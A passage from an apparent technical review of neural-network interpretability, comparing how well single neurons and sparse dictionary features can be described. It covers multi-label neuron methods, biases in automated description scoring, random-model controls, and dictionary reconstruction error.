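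A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1).

| Input z | Gate g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), along w₁ + w₂ | 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| (3, −3), along w₁ − w₂ | 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| (−3, 3) | −3 | 3 | −0.4 |
| (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 0.4 |

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked these two directions on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average input direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

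They attribute the near-right angle between the two directions to w₁ and w₂ being nearly perpendicular themselves. But the dot product of w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ is ‖w₁‖² − ‖w₂‖², which is zero when the two vectors have equal length, whatever the angle between them. The angle still matters, because if w₁ and w₂ pointed the same way, w₁ − w₂ would be close to zero and the neuron could hardly ever be strongly negative.

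The split is less clean in the last two rows of the table, where a slightly closed gate gives SiLU a small negative value, which flips the activation's sign. A weak negative activation can come from an open gate with a negative u or from a slightly closed gate with a positive u, so a single label for "negative" would mix the two. Gerstner and Schütze found clear cases of this sign flip in real models. They also note that reversing both w₂ and d leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, so which half counts as positive is arbitrary.

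Separate labels are more informative for the neuron that Choi and colleagues call "West/East coast", which responds to both the Pacific Northwest and the word "east". A single label would have to be something like "American regions", which also includes Texas and Ohio. With two labels, a reader learns that the neuron pushes the residual stream one way for the Pacific Northwest and the opposite way for the east.

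Choi and colleagues found that a neuron's positive and negative activations often represent opposite ends of one contrast. But labeling the two signs separately can give only two labels, and all three meanings of the invented neuron could produce positive activations.

### Clustering what activates the neuron

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sort a neuron's exemplars into groups before describing them. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

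1. Run a large web corpus through the model and rank the texts by the neuron's average activation. Take 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1%, so that the sample is not limited to the very strongest.
2. Turn each text into a vector with a separate language model that places similar texts close together. Sort the vectors into five groups with k-means, which puts each vector in the group whose average is nearest.
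3. Give Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google, the 20 strongest texts in each group, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short label.

PRISM gives every neuron five labels. If a neuron has only one meaning, its labels should be similar, so PRISM uses their average similarity to measure polysemanticity. OpenAI listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

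To test a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the probability that the neuron's average activation is higher on one of these texts than on a random text, so 0.5 is chance. Kopf and colleagues tested 60 neurons in each of two models:

| Model | One label from an earlier method | Average of PRISM's five labels | Best of PRISM's five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
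| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

They emphasise the last column, but it compares the best of five attempts with a single attempt. Their own control shows how much that matters. When they gave GPT-2 neurons labels belonging to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, and the average scored 0.52. The gain over chance is real, but it is about 0.20 and not 0.35. The average label is no better than the old single one, so most of the five labels do not name something that reliably activates the neuron. (The test may be harsh on them, because averaging over a long text dilutes a neuron that is active on only a few tokens.)

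The Llama results are harder to interpret. PRISM's five labels for a Llama neuron were often about as different from one another as labels drawn at random, which could mean that the neurons are very polysemantic or that the labels are poor. PRISM also uses only positive activations, so its labels leave out whatever a Llama neuron's negative activations represent.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters descriptions, whereas PRISM clusters texts. GPT-4o first writes long explanations of the top exemplars, keeping every plausible pattern, and then splits them into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when the symbol # appears". A clustering algorithm groups near-duplicate conditions, determining the number of groups itself, and the method keeps only the condition closest to each group's centre. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition for up to five rounds,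 proposing eight new versions per round based on the earlier versions and their simulation scores.

This gave 4.5 to 5.5 labels per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the labels raised the simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10 in nearly every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. But this gain is over the same labels before rewriting, so it doesn't show whether several labels are better than one. To compare several labels with one, Liu and colleagues print five neurons' labels next to single descriptions made with Transluce's method, but they don't give scores.

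One of the five suggests that more labels can be worse. Transluce's method described neuron 12,085 in layer 5 as responding to certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Pullman, usually near the name of a university. NeuronScope's three labels are the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and names of any populated place in the world. Each label includes the one before it, so they don't describe three separate meanings, and the last is as uninformative as the broad label in the invented example.

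### Reading the meanings from the weights

Both methods depend on which texts researchers run through the model. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for a neuron's meanings in its weights instead. Multiplying a weight vector by the model's output matrix gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. For a neuron with a single clear concept, most of these numbers are small and a few are very large. This pattern has high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are.

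Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector w and searches for a rotated version v that minimises

loss = 1 − cos(v, w) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores)

The cosine keeps v close to the neuron, and the kurtosis term pulls it towards a direction that concerns only a few tokens. The method then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. A language model describes each one from its top 50 tokens and the texts that fit it best.

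One study tested the channels of 100 random neurons in each of two layers in two models. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched the channel's description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 71% of channels passed, compared with 49% of SAE features chosen for their closeness to the same weights and a random baseline of 25%. In Gemma-2-2B, only 46% to 47% of channels passed. Subtracting a channel from the neuron's weights suppressed the neuron's response to that channel's concept but not to other concepts, which is evidence that the separate meanings exist in the neuron and not only in the labels.

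ROTATE also provides the best evidence so far that several labels describe a neuron better than one. Descriptions that combined a neuron's channels won head-to-head comparisons two to three times as often as strong single-description baselines, including one that followed Choi and colleagues' approach. ROTATE's main weakness is that it represents meaning only as a set of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers where weights align well with the vocabulary, and the method may do worse on neurons that respond to syntax or position.

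### Sorting texts by neuron

All these results depend on the quality of the explainer as well as on the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the explainer by using a sorting test that needs no labels. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, is given ten excerpts that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more excerpt, and must pick which unit the last one activates. They ran 500 trials for each setting on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, once with sign-split neurons and once with transcoder features.

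The ten excerpts came either from the top of the unit's activation range or from the whole range, one from each tenth of the ranking. On this test, neurons matched transcoder features at the top of the range but did worse across the whole range.

PRISM's results fit this pattern. When Kopf and colleagues drew texts from the top quarter of the range instead of the top 1%, the best label still scored 0.85. With texts from the bottom quarter, the best label scored 0.69, almost the same as the 0.68 for labels written for groups of random sentences.

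A neuron with several meanings can do well on the sorting test. If unit A is the invented neuron and unit B responds to recipes, the judge sees legal phrases, code and Portuguese on one side and ten recipes on the other, and can easily assign a new Portuguese text to unit A. Such a neuron fails the test only when its meanings overlap with the other unit's. A good result on the strongest excerpts therefore shows that neurons are distinct from one another on those excerpts, but not that each has one meaning.

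A second experiment looked inside single neurons. On a prompt that asks for the translation of the Russian word for "red", one of the active neurons in layer 22 is number 5,039. Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted its strongest activations and found separate clusters for "red", for "transparent" and "clarity", for "display", for "visible" and for "redirect". In one of their transcoders, a feature is active only on "red", and its output direction is roughly

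0.68 × neuron 5,039 + 0.38 × neuron 7,405 + smaller shares of two others

Neuron 7,405 responds to colours in general. When neuron 5,039 is active, it means "red" if 7,405 is also active and probably something else if not. Other neurons in the layer can therefore show which label applies. Not every transcoder separates these meanings, since the matching feature in Gemma Scope mixes "red" and "transparent" just as neuron 5,039 does.

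To see whether this holds generally, they took 50 random neurons and used k-means to sort up to 4,096 strong activations of each into 16 clusters. The clustering used the activations of the other neurons in the layer, so the clusters reflect distinctions that the model itself makes, whereas PRISM groups texts by similarity as measured by an outside model. A judge that saw ten texts from each of two clusters placed a new text correctly 93% of the time. When it instead saw texts that activate the four neurons most closely tied to each cluster, it was right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Sorting the same activations by the features of a trained transcoder gave similar results (94% and 73%).

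### When the labels become a dictionary

A neuron with 16 labelled clusters looks much like 16 dictionary features. Giving each neuron several labels removes the neurons' advantage of a short, fixed list. Llama-3.1-8B has 28,672 sign-split neurons per layer, so PRISM's five labels per neuron would make 143,360 labels per layer, while one of the wider public transcoders for this model has about 131,000 features per layer. Researchers have to choose the number of clusters, as they choose the size of a dictionary, and a different choice gives different labels. They also need a rule for deciding which label applies to a given token, which a dictionary's encoder does for its features.

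Shabalin and Piotrowski combined neurons and dictionary features by training a transcoder that has 16 features for every neuron and lets a feature activate only when its neuron is among the most active. Its fraction of variance unexplained was 0.221, compared with 0.195 for an ordinary transcoder with the same number of active features. Organising a dictionary as sub-meanings of neurons therefore loses little accuracy, which supports the objection that the two approaches can be combined.

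But clustered labels don't change the neuron's activation. Suppose the invented neuron has an activation of 6 on a Portuguese text. It contributes 6d to the layer's output whatever its label. If the label is wrong, or if the activation belongs to no cluster, the description is wrong or missing, but the sum of the neurons' contributions is still exact. In a dictionary without a feature for Portuguese, that contribution would be part of the reconstruction error. Missing labels are likely to be common, because Shabalin and Piotrowski observe that some of a neuron's activations don't belong to any theme. An auditor could at least list those activations and the neurons they came from.

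All of a neuron's meanings share one output vector, so the invented neuron adds the same d for a contract as for a Portuguese sentence. Later layers can tell the two apart only by reading other neurons as well. Giving the neuron several labels therefore solves most of the problem of explaining when it is active, but it can't assign each meaning its own effect. A dictionary feature can have its own output direction, as the "red" feature does by combining four neurons. Explaining what the model does with "red" therefore takes more than a single neuron, however many labels that neuron has.

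### How many labels are enough

The published scores can't settle the number of labels, because they mostly rate labels one at a time. A useful test would score the whole set together, as a single prediction of when the neuron is active, and add labels until the score stops rising. F1, which combines precision and recall, is a suitable score:

F1 = 2 × (active texts that match) / (texts that match + active texts)

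For the invented neuron, the label "legal phrases" alone scores 0.63. Adding "code" raises the score to 0.80, and adding "Portuguese" as well raises it to 0.89. Adding a fourth label, "poetry", would lower the score to 0.75 if it matched 40 texts that never activate the neuron, so three labels are enough.

The test texts would have to cover the whole activation range and include many near misses, such as legal texts on which the neuron is inactive. Otherwise broad labels would score highest again. Researchers would also have to choose the labels on one set of texts, score them on another, and compare the result with a dictionary that has the same total number of descriptions. ROTATE comes closest, since it measures how much of a neuron's activation range its channels explain. That score was 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.20 for the random baseline, so even 50 channels left much of the range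 unexplained. Kopf and colleagues list the effect of changing the number of clusters as future work.

The number of labels a neuron needs probably varies, as the two-peaked scores in some of Llama's layers suggest. NeuronScope's average of about five labels for Llama comes from the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well have more meanings than most. If so, giving every neuron five labels would give many of them labels they don't need, and each extra label could be wrong.

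## Whether dictionary features score higher because they are better units

Dictionary features usually get higher description scores than neurons, as Anthropic's researchers found in a one-layer model and again in Claude 3 Sonnet. The gap varies widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, one research group measured a difference of 0.26 in accuracy between SAE features and a short list of neurons, and another measured 0.01.

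A score depends on the exemplars, the explainer and the scorer as well as on the unit. Features may therefore score higher than neurons because they are better units, because the pipeline works better on them, or both.

### How a pipeline can favour sparse units

Many current pipelines use explainer prompts designed for dictionary features, which are active on very few tokens. EleutherAI's prompt, for example, shows ordinary text with markers around the active tokens, which works well when two or three tokens in an excerpt are active. A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so without a cutoff the markers would surround nearly every token. OpenAI's 2023 prompt instead listed every token next to its activation.

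The explainer's instructions matter too. Paulo and colleagues asked their explainer for short descriptions and told it, "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." But a list is the correct description of the invented neuron that responds to legal phrases, code and Portuguese.

The choice of exemplars has a less predictable effect. Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE feature whose strongest exemplars are about buffers, things that separate or protect. A description based on those exemplars scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Exemplars from the whole activation range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and a description that covered them scored 0.95 and 0.93. Another feature responds most strongly to text about food and leftovers. A description based on its strongest exemplars scored 0.89 on both tests, while one based on a random sample was vague, mentioning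 prepositions and articles, and scored close to chance.

Across more than 500 features, the median fuzzing score was 0.77 when the exemplars came evenly from the whole range of activations and 0.73 when they came only from the strongest. The drop is probably larger for neurons, because in the sorting test they became harder to tell apart outside their strongest activations. When the exemplars come only from the strongest activations, the pipeline favours features if the test texts come from the whole range, but makes neurons look better than they are if the test texts also come from the strongest.

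The inactive texts in a detection test cause a subtler problem. Suppose that a unit is active on a fraction p of tokens, independently of one another, and that each text has 32 tokens. The chance that a random text contains no active token is

(1 − p)³²

A feature active on 0.01% of tokens has a 99.7% chance of staying inactive throughout a random text of the length used in the test, so almost any such text can serve as an inactive example, and most will have nothing to do with the description. For a neuron active on a third of tokens, the chance is about two in a million. To run the test on neurons, researchers have to set an activation cutoff or keep only the most active neurons on each token, and either step changes the unit they are describing.

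### EleutherAI's comparison

Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token and ran them through the same pipeline as SAE features. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions from 40 exemplars and also scored them. Each test had 100 active texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones, so guessing would score about 0.5. These are the median scores:

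| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features on MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
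| SAE with random, untrained weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions chosen at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Paulo and colleagues say that a top-k restriction makes neurons more interpretable, but the table has no row for neurons without it. Llama's neurons did no better than the features of an untrained SAE.

Paulo and colleagues' changes to the pipeline affected scores much less than this. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter explainer with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70, and using the smaller model as the scorer had the same effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human explainer both scored 0.75. But they tested all these changes on SAE features, and they didn't try an explainer that could give a neuron several labels, or one that described positive and negative activations separately.

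Sparsity is a more likely explanation for part of the gap. In the Llama comparison, 32 of 14,336 neurons (0.22%) were active on each token, compared with fewer than 60 of 262,000 features (about 0.02%). The average neuron was active about ten times as often as the average feature. The smaller Gemma SAE allows a fairer comparison because its features were active about as often as the top 32 neurons. Its features still scored 0.11 higher on both tests, so matching the sparsity does not remove the gap. However, the match is only approximate, and the explainer still had to give each neuron a single short label.

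### Neurons on a benchmark for dictionaries

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues reached a very different result with SAEBench, a set of tests normally used to compare dictionaries. They treated each neuron as a dictionary feature, with its activation as the feature's activation and its output vector as the feature's direction. They tested every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. They compared the neurons with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs and, for only two of the models, with transcoders. They also tested a version that kept the ten largest neuron activations on each token, and a baseline of MLP layers with random weights.

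The table gives the main results for the middle layers of two models:

| Units | Description score | Absorption (lower is better) | Probing | Removing a false cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all neurons | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B, top 10 neurons | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
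| Gemma-2-2B, random weights | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all neurons | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 10 neurons | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random weights | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.05 |

Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can recognise a property such as sentiment from a few units. The last column measures whether deleting 20 units can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when it should identify a profession. A perfect score is 1, but Ye and colleagues found this measure unstable and advise caution with it. Another test measured whether changing units could alter one fact about an entity without affecting its other attributes. With both kinds of unit, the other attributes nearly always stayed the same (0.94 to 0.99), but the intended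 change almost never happened (0.012 or less).

Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer only limited advantages over neurons, though they acknowledge that SAEs had slightly but consistently higher description scores. In Gemma, the SAE scored 0.10 above the random layers, the top ten neurons 0.09 and the full set of neurons 0.03. In Llama, the margins were 0.16, 0.15 and 0.10. The top ten neurons therefore have at least nine-tenths of the SAE's margin, but they reproduce only 16% of the variance in Gemma's layer output and 24% in Llama's, compared with 70% and 59% for the SAEs.

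The test also gives a high score to a judge who calls every text inactive. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines SAEBench's description score as the unweighted share of texts that the judge classifies correctly. Ye and colleagues describe a test with 14 texts, exactly two of them active. With that mix, such a judge would score 12/14, or 0.86, which is higher than every average in the table. Even if four texts were active, the judge would score 0.71, the same as Gemma's full set of neurons.

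An overly narrow description therefore loses little accuracy. With two active texts out of 14, a description that fits no text scores 0.86, while a broad one that fits both active texts and wrongly fits four others scores 10/14, or 0.71. Broad descriptions are more common for frequently active units, so plain accuracy on this mix favours sparse units, including neurons made sparse by a top-ten rule.

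That may help to explain the conflict over Llama. EleutherAI's top 32 neurons were close to chance on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, while Ye and colleagues' top ten almost matched the SAE on a test with mostly inactive texts. The neurons also differed in sparsity. In Ye and colleagues' Gemma comparison, neurons were more selective than SAE features, with 10 of 9,216 neurons (0.1%) active on each token, compared with about 100 of 16,384 features (0.6%). EleutherAI's Llama neurons were far less selective than the SAE features.

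### Ratings by a person

Ye and colleagues also had one author rate 200 units from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, 50 of each kind. The annotator saw the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, in random order, without being told which kind of unit it was. "Superficial" units respond to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and "conceptual" units respond to a topic or other broader idea.

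| Kind of unit | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

SAE features and neurons were about equally interpretable. Of 50 units of each type, 15 SAE features and 14 neurons were interpretable, compared with 27 transcoder features. The gap of 13 between transcoder features and neurons is unlikely to be chance (a two-sample test gives a p-value of about 0.01), but most of the gain came from superficial units.

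These results rest on one person's judgement, and that person seems to have used a strict standard. In the blind rating by Dunefsky and colleagues, 38 of 50 SAE features were interpretable, though in a different model and layer. Neurons look most like features in the ten texts that activate them most strongly, so a rating across the whole range of activations might have shown a difference between the two.

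The type of each unit was also not fully hidden. In a separate task, an annotator guessed the type and correctly identified 86% of the ordinary neurons, because their activations were small and varied a lot. The annotator identified only 13% of SAE features and 18% of transcoder features. That clue could bias a rater who expects neurons to be hard to interpret. Ratings from several independent people who saw no activation values would be stronger evidence.

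### Readable features from random models

SAE features can also score high when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the originals. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that description scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

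This is possible because text has sparse structure of its own. Suppose a vector x is a sum of two concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = s₁(Wd₁) + s₂(Wd₂)

The concepts and their strengths are the same and only their directions have changed, so a dictionary can still find them. Heap and colleagues show in toy examples that random networks with nonlinear functions can also preserve this structure, and may even sharpen it, but they don't establish that this is the cause in full-sized models.

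However, features from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while the later layers of trained models had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. The description score doesn't reflect this difference because a feature for one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score can't show that SAEs have found what trained models learned, not that SAEs miss it.

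EleutherAI's table also includes the opposite control, an untrained SAE on a trained model, whose features scored barely above chance. Training the SAE seems to matter more for readable features than training the model does. This weakens the argument that SAE features score higher because they are the model's real units.

Another control restricts the dictionary instead of changing the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose output directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. On a test with 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 that did not, these SAEs scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for normal training. The restriction still leaves plenty of room for learning, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to a random direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to another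 direction perpendicular to the random one. A stricter version, in which each feature's input direction was completely random, did much worse, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

Neither control shows that neurons are better. A fair comparison needs the random baseline for both kinds of unit. Ye and colleagues include random MLP layers, but they don't train a dictionary on a random model, so their table can't show how much of the SAE's score such a dictionary would get.

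### How far the pipeline can move a score

Scores can change a lot even when the units are all neurons. Transluce's descriptions of Llama neurons scored 0.46 higher than OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, and about half of that increase came from the fine-tuned simulator. The rest came from a better explainer and choosing the best of 25 descriptions, but also from a different model and different texts, so the explainer's share is unknown.

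Even the arrangement of the test texts can affect scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 of OpenAI's neurons, on which GPT-4's simulator had scored 0.160. OpenAI's files list each neuron's most active excerpts first, and a rule that ignored the description and predicted activity only in the first five excerpts scored 0.227. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat optimistic, but the result still shows how much scores depend on separating strong excerpts from random ones.

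Chen found a similar problem in fuzzing tests of SAE features on Neuronpedia. Each active text was cropped so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. The stored data don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks. A rule that only counted marks, which doesn't rely on the least certain part of the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

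The language models don't seem to have used the clue. In the few cases where the middle token and the right answer disagreed, they rarely followed the middle token. On ordinary text without these clues, a commercial scoring model had a simulation score of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions contain useful information. Still, a comparison of neurons and features should report the best score that a rule based on these clues gets on each, because the clues may be stronger for one than for the other.

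*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored SAE features from two models while varying the source of the texts, the random draw of active texts, the explainer and the wording of the description. For both models and every kind of score, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. A different draw from the same source could produce a list of the ten highest-scoring features that overlapped with the original no more than expected by chance.

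Detection was the most stable of the four scores, and fuzzing was unreliable under every change. However, Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.59 for detection. Both findings can hold, because a score can agree with human ratings on one set of texts and still change when different texts are used.

These results cast more doubt on rankings of individual units than on comparisons of averages. Across four sources of text, the average detection score for Pythia's features stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, a much smaller range than the gap EleutherAI found between neurons and features. The average simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. Van der Ben and colleagues compared different SAEs and did not test neurons, so it is unknown how these choices affect a comparison between neurons and features.

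### An experiment that would separate the causes

Finding out whether the units or the pipeline cause the difference in scores needs a crossed design, which runs every kind of unit through every explainer. One explainer would write a single short description of each unit, as EleutherAI's does. The other, suited to neurons, would write several labels per unit and choose the best set from many candidates. Both would describe sign-split neurons and transcoder features from the same layer, and the same scorer would test all the descriptions.

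A fair comparison would need neurons and dictionary features to be equally sparse. *Sparse Transformer* shows how much sparsity matters. Its model with 8 active neurons per token scored 0.866 on descriptions, while an ordinary model with equally wide layers scored 0.667. Matching the number of active units per token is not enough, because the average unit in a larger dictionary is then active less often. The comparison should instead match how often the average unit is active, so a dictionary with four times as many units would need four times as many active on each token.

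Exemplars and test texts would have to come from the whole activation range. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which scores features without an explainer, found that the features with the highest accuracy stayed accurate at weak activations, while accuracy for the others fell sharply. A test restricted to strong activations would miss this difference. The inactive texts should include near misses, and accuracy should count active and inactive texts equally so that always predicting "inactive" scores only 0.5.

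Finally, the whole experiment would run again on a copy of the model with random weights, with a new transcoder trained on that copy. Here are some invented results:

| Units | One short label | Several labels, best of many |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features, trained model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Neurons, trained model | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Transcoder features, random model | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Neurons, random model | 0.55 | 0.57 |

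Features score 0.14 higher than neurons with one short label and 0.06 higher with several labels. More than half of the original gap therefore came from using an explainer that didn't suit neurons. The remaining gap of 0.06 is the difference when each kind of unit has the explainer that suits it best.

With several labels, features score 0.11 higher in the trained model than in the random one, and neurons score 0.19 higher. On these numbers, features would be easier to read than neurons, but more of their score would come from structure that exists before training. If the gap instead stayed at 0.14 in both columns and the random model's features scored only 0.55, the result would support the view that features are better units.

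Researchers could also swap the scorer, which would double the size of the table. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind on two SAE designs in eight models. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral-Small-24B scored them, and then the two swapped roles. In five of the models, the new design improved the scores of the most important features in both arrangements, so the choice of scorer doesn't explain that gain.

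Even the full experiment would test only how well a description predicts when a unit is active. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. A neuron with a clear effect but no clear trigger would also score badly in every cell of the table, however good the explainer. Scoring how each neuron and feature affects the model's output would show whether the lower-scoring list contains more units of this kind.

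## What a dictionary leaves out, and what a short list of neurons leaves out

Each description score covers only one unit, so every feature in a dictionary, or every neuron on a list of the strongest ones, can score well while the set as a whole misses much of what the layer does.

### The error term

A dictionary splits each activation vector x into two parts:

x = x̂ + e

The features account for the reconstruction x̂. The rest of the activation is the error term e, a dense vector that differs on every token and has no description.

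In the middle MLP layers that Ye and colleagues tested, the error accounts for 30% of the variance for the Gemma-2-2B SAE, 36% for the Gemma-2-2B transcoder and 41% for the Llama-3.1-8B SAE.

To test how much the error matters, researchers usually replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how much the loss rises. When He and colleagues did this with their wider SAE on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose by 0.162, which means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 15%. On chat text with the instruction-tuned model, the loss rose by only 0.090, probably because chat tasks are less sensitive to errors in the vector and not because the SAE fits that model better.

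Many papers report a friendlier number, the loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

loss recovered = (H₀ − H′) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal loss, H′ is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.2 and 13.0. The score is 0.98, even though the loss rose more than in the Llama example. A model with its residual stream set to zero can hardly predict anything, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

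If the error consisted only of rare concepts that a wider dictionary would pick up, more training would fix it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this is at most part of the answer. They fitted a matrix B to predict the error from the original activations:

e ≈ Bx

Depending on the dictionary, this linear fit explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces of the activations. They call the unpredictable remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, wider dictionaries had less error overall, but at a fixed L0 the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. If that trend continues, some nonlinear error will remain at any dictionary width.

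They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable features, which suggests that this part contains few concepts that lack a feature. The nonlinear part still harms the model's predictions, because each part of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. Narrow and wide dictionaries tend to fail on the same tokens, so a narrow dictionary's errors can be used to predict where a wider one will do badly.

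### Splitting and absorption

The limit on active features can also distort the features themselves. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues involving base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. All three descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the larger dictionary has to work out that they belong together.

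Absorption is worse because it makes descriptions wrong. In the earlier example, the feature for words that start with L is inactive on "lion" because training can add that feature's output direction to the "lion" feature's. The "lion" feature can then rebuild the whole vector alone, and the sparsity limit favours this because it takes one fewer active feature. Karvonen and colleagues describe the typical result as a feature that is active on 95% of words beginning with S and inexplicably inactive on the other 5%. Its exemplars don't show these exceptions, because they contain only words on which it is active.

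One remedy is a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the vector on its own, and so must longer and longer parts. General features near the start therefore can't rely on specific features further on to cover their exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than the others but did best on absorption and on separating concepts. A dictionary that reconstructs better is therefore not always a better list of parts. For example, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible vector would reconstruct perfectly with one active feature but explain nothing.

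Neurons had almost no absorption in Ye and colleagues' tests, but layers with random weights also had almost none, so the result is weak evidence that neurons represent such concepts cleanly.

### No natural dictionary size

A dictionary could still give a definitive list of parts if its features settled down at some size. Leask and colleagues looked for such a size with eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Four of them are shown here:

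| Features | L0 | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

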